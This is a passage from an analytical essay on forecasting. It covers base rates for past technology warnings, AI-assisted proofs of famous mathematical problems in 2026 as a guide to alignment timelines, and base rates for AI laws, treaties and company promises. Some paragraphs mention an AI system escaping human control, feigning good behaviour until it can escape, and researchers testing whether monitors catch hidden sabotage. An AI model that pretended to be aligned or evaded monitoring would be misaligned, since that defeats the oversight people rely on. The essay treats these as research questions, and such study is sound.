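| A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere (1942) | Physicists calculated that it could not | No | No |
| Share that came true | | 17% | 50% |

Several of these verdicts could be disputed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and the signal for action on CFCs to 1974. Asbestos is easy to score because people ignored the warning for so long. The ozone layer thinned badly over Antarctica, so a coder could count the CFC warning as having already come true, which would raise the stricter score to 33%. The table lists this warning as "no" because the larger harm, a worldwide rise in skin cancer from continued production, did not happen on the scale people feared.

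The Y2K bug was a real fault, because many programs stored years as two digits. But countries that did little to prepare also had few serious failures, so the danger may have been many small breakdowns rather than a collapse of society. There is better evidence about the warnings over recombinant DNA. Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and governments later relaxed them. Laboratories then did enormous numbers of experiments without causing the epidemics that some had feared. If the strict rules had stayed, it would be much harder to tell whether they had prevented anything.

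The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", in a passage that Ridley quotes. Defenders of his population warning therefore can't excuse it by saying that better crops averted the famines. Big Think also blames the alarm for forced sterilisation in India and for China's one-child policy.

Physicists on the American bomb project themselves raised and answered the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues fairly definitively ruled it out. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly considered a risk of three in a million the most he could accept. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* equates this to about 7,000 expected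 deaths in the population of 1945. It would be odd to call this episode a panic, and nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI.

Someone classifying the warnings leniently could credit the Asilomar rules with preventing an epidemic and better crops with preventing the famines, which would raise the looser score to 83%. These six warnings are famous partly because they are hard to classify, so none of the percentages is a usable base rate. They do show why researchers should count a harm as averted only if there is evidence beyond its absence, such as damage measured before people acted or harm in places where people did not act. The CFC warning easily meets this standard, the Y2K warning meets it only for the software fault, and the population bomb warning does not meet it.

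### Existing counts

Of the counts so far, one in a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur has the best sampling frame. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of the book, Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed by 1977. Scientists have since learned much more about many of them. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so 58% came true. With only 31 cases, random error alone means the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The list also includes only warnings controversial enough to attract attention.

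Mazur also found early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The amount of media hype did not indicate whether a warning was true.

The European Environment Agency's original volume describes 14 hazards that people acted on too late. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the fear and scientists had later become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

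| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics overlooked other dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were US restrictions on food irradiation, extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, and a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu. The flu campaign shows the risk of relying on a small reference class. Officials knew that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested that another was due. They had vaccinated 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming.

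Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, count as false alarms, but this figure excludes false warnings that didn't lead to government restrictions. The MMR scare, for example, isn't counted because no government restricted the vaccine, although large studies found no link with autism. If all 11 unregulated alarms are counted as false, and the unsettled and mixed cases are left out, 15 of 43 warnings were false and 65% were true. This slightly understates how often the warnings were right, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker went bankrupt under injury claims. If only the 28 real risks count as true, out of all 88 cases, the share is 32%.

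Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling many uncertain risks real. For example, that version treated children's assumed exposure to contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. Coders can also disagree about the same case. Mazur considers the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled.

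Hansen and Tickner's sample probably leans towards false alarms, because it came largely from authors who complained about excessive regulation. Even so, about a third of the cases were real risks. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their evidence can't establish that, because nobody selected the false alarms and the missed dangers by the same rule.

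### How warnings get into the record

Pessimists Archive, the collection that AI's defenders cite most, reprints old newspaper alarms about bicycles, electricity, radio and much else. The investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have both used it to argue against fears about AI. Feifer (2018), who worked on a podcast of the same name, describes its subjects as "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". That rule excludes asbestos and leaded petrol, which people stopped taking for granted because the warnings were right. The archive shows that respectable people can fear harmless things, but it can't be used to estimate how often such fears are justified, because it only includes technologies that people came to accept.

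*Late lessons* has the opposite selection bias, toward warnings that came true. After a disaster, historians look for the first person who warned of it, and they can usually find someone. They have little reason to look for a scientist who warned about a product that turned out to be safe.

Publicity also distorts the sample. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions through internet searches for *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019). In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), they found that predictions mentioning uncertainty had a smaller online presence, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did. A search for famous predictions therefore tends to find the overconfident ones. Other warnings may never be made. Price, in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), points out that scientists who raise unusual dangers risk disapproval as doomsayers, which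 gives them a reason to keep quiet.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes how worries about novels, radio and smartphones each attracted attention and research money, often to little effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar pattern in alarm over magazines. These accounts are good evidence that worries about technology recur, but weaker evidence that the worries were false, especially if research tends to move on before settling them.

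Recent data still do not show how often warnings about technologies come true. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) analyses 12,924 news stories from four regions and finds that North American coverage of AI emphasises caution more than innovation. It measures the tone of the stories but does not check whether their warnings came true.

### Warnings of extinction

Even a good count of how often ordinary warnings came true would be weak evidence about extinction. Most of the warnings in these collections concern harms that leave survivors, who can study the first victims and change course. Mazur's 58% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, and mistaken fears about bicycles are equally poor evidence that it won't.

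AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 past efforts to prepare for dangers and found that most had plenty of opportunity to learn from mistakes. This was one of the main ways they differed from the usual picture of work on AI risk. The survey suggests that either AI will also turn out to give useful feedback or it really is unusual. The findings rest on about half an hour of research per case, which isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

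The record of extinction warnings can also only look bad because, as Rode and Fischbeck observe, people see apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. It is fair to trust a forecaster less after a failed date, but a run of failures is subject to the same survivorship bias as humanity's long record without extinction. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses a version of the argument from failed warnings that relies on religious prophecies. One reply is that the accuracy of prophets is not evidence of how accurate scientists are, because the two groups reach their predictions so differently.

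Narrowing the class to dangers that many experts took seriously leaves very few cases. *Memetic Judo #1* lists three: mass starvation from population growth, ozone loss and climate change. It scores the first as false and the other two as true or probably true but largely averted. Its purpose is to answer people who dismiss AI risk. None of the three cases was a clear prediction of extinction.

A commenter on the request for a dataset suggested a closer match to AI, the fear in the early 2000s of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. Some of the people who took that fear seriously later worried about AI, and one group expected the technology within about ten years. The technology never arrived, so the forecast of its timing was wrong and the warning about its effects remains untested. AI, by contrast, already exists and has recently improved faster than many forecasters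 expected.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies' warnings work as marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Others think the people who build a technology deserve more attention because they know it best. People in the field raised three of the six warnings in the first table, about gene splicing, Y2K and the atmosphere, and only the Y2K danger was real. Scientists eventually dropped the other two fears because a calculation or long experience had answered them, but AI researchers do not yet have an equivalent answer.

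## How long hard problems take to solve, as a guide to alignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. One way to estimate how long alignment research will take is to look at how long other hard problems took to solve. If such problems usually stay open for a century, anyone who expects AGI within 20 years should not count on having a solution by then.

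### How long conjectures stay open

The best data come from mathematics. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected conjectures (statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved) from Wikipedia and noted when people posed and settled each one. The share still open after t years closely follows the curve

2^(−t/117),

so half of them were still open after 117 years. That is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 170 of settling any given conjecture in any given year, which is the figure Davidson used for mathematical conjectures. If alignment were a typical member of this class, researchers would have a 6% chance of solving it within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty.

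On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide when work on alignment began.

Some of the conjectures are still unsolved, and leaving them out would make the waits look too short, since slow problems are the most likely to be unfinished. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, treats each unsolved problem as an incomplete observation. We know that it takes at least as long as it has been open, but not how much longer. Bergal used the standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share still open after t years as

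S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

The product covers every age up to t at which somebody solved a problem. Here dᵢ is the number of problems solved at that age, and nᵢ is the number that had stayed open at least that long.

Suppose mathematicians solved three problems after 10, 40 and 90 years, and two others have been open for 20 and 60 years so far. The median for the solved problems is 40 years. An estimate that includes the unsolved ones begins at 10 years, when one of the five problems was solved and 80% remained open. The calculation at 40 years leaves out the problem that is only 20 years old, because nobody knows whether it will last that long. One of the other three was solved at 40 years, which leaves two thirds of 80%, or 53%, still open. Because that is more than half, the estimated median rises to the next solution time, 90 years.

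Survival analysis can't correct for how problems get onto the list. Suppose that every year mathematicians pose 100 easy problems, which take a year each, and one hard problem, which takes a century. At any moment about 100 easy and 100 hard problems are open, so half the problems on a list of open problems are hard, although only 1% of the problems posed are. Bergal points out that especially hard conjectures may also be more notable. But people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the waits look too short. The excess of hard problems may not matter much for alignment, since researchers already know they can't solve it in a year.

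Comparable data for engineering are scarce. Davidson's median of 75 years for ambitious technologies leaves out unfinished projects such as fusion power.

### The results of 2026

In 2026 AI helped settle a series of problems that had been open for decades. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports the first two. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when one polynomial transformation can undo another. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* reports that in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems, each open for at least ten years.

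The most famous problems were solved in the autumn. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to show that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result that needs no such force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

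Four days later, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under limits such as a budget. A strongly polynomial algorithm is efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. In "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) explains in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?".

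| Problem | Open since | Years open | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | True |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934, and a prize problem since 2000 | 92 | Speeds can become infinite |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 87 | False in three or more dimensions |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 | False |
| Invariant subspace problem | About 1950 | About 75 | Some operators have no such subspace |
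| Strongly polynomial linear programming | About 1979 | About 47 | An algorithm exists |

Some of the starting dates are matters of convention. Linear programming, for example, is dated from the first efficient algorithm whose number of steps depended on the digits.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes this as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine ("Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture", December 2026).

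### How much faster problems are falling

A table of solved problems can't show how much faster problems are now being solved, because it leaves out those that AI has failed to solve. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) avoids this by using lists mathematicians had drawn up beforehand, including David Hilbert's, Stephen Smale's and the seven Millennium Prize problems. By August, AI had helped to solve two problems on these lists and half of another, which METR considered only weak evidence of acceleration. The Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and strongly polynomial linear programming, all on at least one of the lists, have also been solved since then.

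The simplest test is the Millennium problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). By then the seven problems had been open for a total of about 157 years since 2000, so the rate was one solution per 157 problem-years, close to Bergal's 1 in 170. Two of the remaining six were solved in 2026. At Bergal's rate, the chance of two or more being solved in one year was about 1 in 1,900.

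AI may not deserve all the credit. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written without AI. Williams reports that they are still working through its 900 pages. If the proof is correct, people would have proved the hypothesis at about this time even without AI.

OpenAI's release of 6 October covers a much larger set of problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems, and Bergal's curve gives the same share for famous conjectures after ten years of human work. Most of the 4,000 are less famous, though, and were probably easier.

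### Counting work instead of years

A rate per year is useful only if the amount of work done each year stays roughly the same. This is the issue Davidson faced when he chose whether a trial should be a year or a quantity of research. If every unit of work has the same small chance κ of solving a problem, the chance that the problem is still open after a total of W units is

e^(−κW).

If people suddenly do fifty times as much work each year, a half-life of 117 years shrinks to 2.3 years, even though the problem is as hard as before.

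The Navier–Stokes result looks less abrupt when measured this way. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it, so its 88 hours amount to roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) also stresses the human research that came first, which this total leaves out.

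Other problems took very little work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Many of these problems had probably stayed open because few people had worked on them, rather than because they needed a century of thought. Knowing how much work had gone into each one would be more informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes estimates of how long an expert would need for each of its open problems and how many people have made serious attempts.

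Failed attempts are also weak evidence if the effort was small or the system was less capable. In August, Understanding AI noted that OpenAI had tried its model on the Millennium problems without success, but OpenAI solved one the next month.

The extra work also does not reach every problem. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complains that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Famous mathematical problems attract this effort because a solution is impressive and easy to recognise. Alignment will benefit only if developers spend a comparable amount of computation on it and AI systems are as good at alignment research as they are at mathematics.

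### Theorems and safety engineering

Mathematicians knew within about a day that the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to understand the argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers compiled the proof and ran it through several independent checkers. They also confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Errors are easier to miss without such checks, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others.

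Alignment researchers have not agreed on a statement of the problem that a solution could be checked against. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses game theory to study how long capable AI agents would take to coordinate with people, and Nayebi says in it that theorists still have to work out what the guarantees "even are". A computer could check such a theorem, but not whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system or whether "human preferences" in the theorem means what people care about. Physics World observes that posing mathematical problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them. If much of alignment work is finding the right problem to pose, AI's success with problems that mathematicians had already posed is a weak guide to how long alignment will take.

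Alignment may also be more like making boilers safe than proving a theorem. Steamboat explosions became much rarer over several decades, but no one solved the problem in any particular year. If alignment is like this, its "time to solution" has no clear meaning, and forecasters should ask how quickly failures are becoming rarer and how rare they need to be. Partial progress would then be valuable even without a complete solution, but an improvement that works on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones.

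The other important difference is the deadline. Mathematicians lost little by waiting 167 years, but a solution to alignment may be useless if it comes after an AI system has escaped human control. Suppose that in each year researchers have a small constant chance a of solving alignment and developers have a small constant chance b of building a system that is dangerous without a solution. If the two are independent, the chance that alignment comes first is about

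a / (a + b).

With a at 1/170 and b at 1/20, this probability is 11%. It stays at 11% if AI makes both alignment research and the development of dangerous systems fifty times faster, because it depends only on the ratio of a to b. If AI makes only alignment research ten times faster, the probability rises to 54%. If AI makes only the development of dangerous systems ten times faster, it falls to about 1%. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore good news for alignment only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

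### Will AI speed up alignment research?

Some researchers have built their plans on the hope that AI will speed up alignment research. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, announced a project to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then scale it up with large amounts of computation. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after both had left. The argument for the approach is that people find it much easier to judge alignment research than to produce it, so they could use research done by AI systems without fully trusting those systems.

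The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite view. Its page *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* argues that the main difficulty in aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) is how deadly mistakes would be, more than the shortage of time. Scholars long agreed that the Sun goes around the Earth, and gave up that view only after observations such as Galileo's discovery of moons circling Jupiter. They could be wrong for centuries and still correct themselves, but researchers who wrongly agree that a superintelligent system is safe may not survive to find out. More research, by people or by AI, helps less if nobody can repeat the decisive test.

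There is also a practical reason to expect AI to be slower to help with alignment than with mathematics. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that developers can train models cheaply on tasks with checkable answers, while other tasks may require slow and expensive feedback. It considers it plausible that broad automation will lag superhuman math AI by two to five years or more. Williams likewise thinks the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

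Both sides can point to parts of alignment research that fit their view. Researchers can hide sabotage in a program and measure how often a monitoring system catches it, and AI will probably speed up work that they can score this way. It is much harder to score a method for ensuring that a system behaves well once it is able to escape control, because its good behaviour before then might be a pretence. If most of the remaining work is this harder kind, how fast AI now solves mathematical problems is weak evidence of how soon researchers will solve alignment.

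## Base rates for laws, treaties and other government action on AI

Governments have passed many thousands of laws and agreed to hundreds of treaties, some of them on dangerous technologies, whereas nobody has solved alignment or built AGI. Forecasters can therefore use counts of past laws and treaties to predict what governments will do about AI, and they can check many of these predictions within a year or two.

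### How often bills become law

The US Congress passes very few of the bills its members introduce. Rogers (2025), who writes for a company that tracks legislation, counts 19,316 measures introduced in 2023–24. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, counts 274 that became law, or 1.4%. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that this was the fewest laws since at least the 1980s. The tables in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2017) imply higher rates of 3.2% for 2015–16 and about 8% for 1947–48.

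The present Congress had enacted 101 laws by late June 2026. Its members introduced 11,815 measures in 2025 alone, by Rogers's later count, so fewer than 1% of measures had become law by then. That share will probably rise, because Congress leaves much of its work to the end of a term. The Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* reports that 148 measures became law between mid-November 2022 and early January 2023, the last weeks of that term.

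These percentages depend on what people count. Rogers gives a success rate of 3.3% for 2023–24 rather than 1.4%, because his total of 636 successes includes ceremonial measures. The number of bills introduced is also a poor measure of the number of serious proposals. Volden and Wiseman (2025) point out in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* that one congressman introduced 521 funding bills on a single day in March 2023, and none went any further. Members also often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and at most one copy can become law.

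A bill's chances are much better once it has left committee. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed about 550 Senate bills per Congress that had left committee, and more than 700 per Congress that the House had passed and sent to the Senate.

| Fate of the bill | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill past committee: became law by itself | 24% | 21% | 29% |
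| Senate bill past committee: became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| House-passed bill sent to the Senate: became law either way | 35% | 36% | 40% |

The second row is growing because members increasingly attach their proposals to bills that Congress has to pass. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* explains that researchers find these attachments by comparing the texts of bills. In 2023–24, members used the annual defence bill most often. Hundreds of bills became law inside larger packages in those two years, so the 1.4% may be too low by half or more as a measure of how many proposals succeeded.

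### Chip controls in the 2026 defence bill

In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to add three bills on AI chips to its defence bill. Faisal (2026) summarises them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relying partly on a Bloomberg report. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

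A forecaster could use any of several reference classes, each narrower than the last.

| Reference class | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| All measures introduced, 2023–24 | 1.4% became law |
| Senate bills past committee, 2017–22 | 31% to 47% became law |
| Amendments that House members proposed to the defence bill in 2024 | About 25% got a vote |
| Provisions in both chambers' versions of a bill | No published rate, but probably close to 100% |

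The third row comes from June 2024, when House members submitted more than 1,300 amendments and the Rules Committee allowed votes on 350. It measures only one step toward becoming law. The estimate in the last row is based on procedure. When the two chambers negotiate formally over a bill, their rules forbid the negotiators to drop anything both have approved. Recent defence bills have come out of informal talks, where that rule doesn't apply, but leaders have little reason to remove text that both chambers want.

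The chip measures had strong support by December, though it is not clear that they belong in the last row. In March, a House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month by only 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026), while the Senate's was stuck until after the November elections. Faisal reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three measures, and that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval they needed.

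The closest precedent is the GAIN AI Act, a similar measure that Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove from the defence bill in 2025. Industry groups also lobbied against the new measures. But Faisal describes no agreement between the leaders on the GAIN AI Act like the one they reached in 2026.

The forecast multiplies the chance that Congress passes the defence bill by the chance that the chip measures stay in the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and after 50 successes in 50 attempts the rule of succession gives 51/52, or 98%, for the next one. The chance that the measures stay in is a matter of judgement. If it is 90%, the chance that they become law is about 88%, and a range of 75% to 95% gives 74% to 93%. Using the rate for all bills instead would have given 1.4%.

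That forecast is for some version of the measures. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act, so that it would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than ban them from doing so. A forecaster should decide in advance whether a weakened law counts.

### How long European laws and treaties take

The European Union passes most of the laws that its executive, the European Commission, proposes, so forecasting when a law will pass is usually more useful than forecasting whether it will. The European Parliament's activity report for 2014–19 gives an average of about 18 months for laws that Parliament and governments agree at first reading, the usual route. Large technology laws tend to take longer. The Digital Markets Act took 21 months from proposal to signature, the Digital Services Act 22, the Cyber Resilience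 Act 25 and the General Data Protection Regulation 51.

The EU's AI Act became law in June 2024, 38 months after the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Negotiators had reached a deal in December 2023. The act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were not due to apply until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 more months. The question "When will Europe regulate AI?" therefore has at least three correct answers, depending on whether "regulate" means passing the act, bringing it into force or applying most of its rules.

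Treaties are slower still.

| Treaty | First proposal or talks | Opened for signature | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 29 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1981 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 8 years |

The starting dates are debatable. For instance, the United States did not offer a draft of the non-proliferation treaty until 1965, and counting from then would cut the treaty's total to under five years. The table also leaves out failures. Diplomats have discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, and the treaty they finished in 1996 is still not in force. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but no such treaty exists. Including those two raises the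 median from 11 years to 29.

### A global framework for AI within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year"). If "framework" means a binding treaty in force, the precedents make that very unlikely, and the chance is probably no higher than 1% or 2%. The Montreal Protocol, the fastest of the three, came into force more than 15 months after it was ready to sign. At that pace, an AI treaty would miss the deadline even if negotiators had finished the text on the day Guterres spoke.

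A signed text within a year is a little more likely, but each of the treaties in the table took at least six years to reach that stage. The nearest precedent in subject is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, about two years after its negotiating committee first met. It suggests that a text by November 2027 is possible only if governments start almost immediately and settle for general principles.

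The probability is much higher if a General Assembly resolution or a joint declaration counts. In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both eleven months later, in August 2025. Something similar could easily happen by November 2027, but it is doubtful that a panel that writes reports would amount to independent oversight, because it has no power to inspect a company or stop a training run.

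### How often countries hold back

A treaty or law restricting AI would require countries to give up something they could build. The best-documented decisions of this kind are about nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored getting nuclear weapons, of which 17 started a programme and ten acquired them. So about two thirds of the countries that explored getting nuclear weapons never acquired them.

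Some of these countries did not hold back willingly. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and others lacked the money or the material. Sweden is a better example of restraint, since it had the expertise and gave up its programme. A more serious difficulty is that a halt to AI development might need every capable country to hold back. If each of five countries did so with a probability of two thirds, independently of the others, the chance that all five did would be only 13%. Their decisions would not be independent, though, because a country is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals have. Making such checks possible was one purpose of the inspections under the non-proliferation treaty.

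AI Impacts has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people held back from something with large expected benefits. They include geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. The collection shows that people don't always build whatever is profitable. It can't be used to estimate how often people hold back, because AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the times when people went ahead.

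### Whether companies keep their promises

Governments that have not passed laws often rely on promises from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores use only public information, so a company that kept a promise without saying so would get no credit.

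At and after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models by February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such policies, or 60%. Publishing a policy is easier than following it, and the companies wrote these policies themselves.

Companies may be less likely to keep promises that cost more. In 2023 OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team a year later, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the promised computing power. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that American chemical companies in a voluntary environmental programme were improving more slowly than companies outside it. A reasonable starting estimate is that companies keep 50 to 60% of promises that are cheap to keep and that outsiders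 can check, and a smaller share of those that are expensive and that outsiders can't check.

### When these precedents mislead

Disasters can make governments act far faster than usual. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September governments had agreed a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. This was quick partly because the convention required little of governments and needed only three countries to bring it into force. People remember the disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate the following April.

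A forecaster can allow for disasters by splitting the estimate. If d is the chance of a disaster in the period, the chance of a law is

d × P(law after a disaster) + (1 − d) × P(law without one).

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and a law has a 50% chance of passing after a disaster and a 3% chance otherwise, the law's overall chance of passing is 7.7%. About two thirds of that comes from the disaster scenario, so an estimate based only on how often bills ordinarily pass would leave out most of the probability.

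The effect of a jump in public attention is harder to judge. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a controversy over Nvidia and China in November 2026 led members of Congress to demand a review of chip policy. At a hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed computers with its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The attention may have helped with this last step, but senators were already adding such measures to the defence bill in July, when Beijing denounced them (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to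 global supply chains*).

The technology can also change before legislators finish a law. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Parliament and governments then had to add rules for these models during negotiations. A forecaster could have predicted the law's date correctly and still been wrong about its contents.

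Base rates for bills also exclude what governments do without new legislation. The US Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 under powers it already had. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return within weeks. Such measures can be introduced and withdrawn quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued.

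### Scored forecasts

Few forecasts of AI policy have been scored, because the main forecasting projects have mostly scored predictions about benchmarks, revenue and other technologies. The nearest results concern politics more broadly and don't include a test of a forecast about a particular law. AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the rise in public concern about technology in 2025, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was less accurate about politics than about technology.

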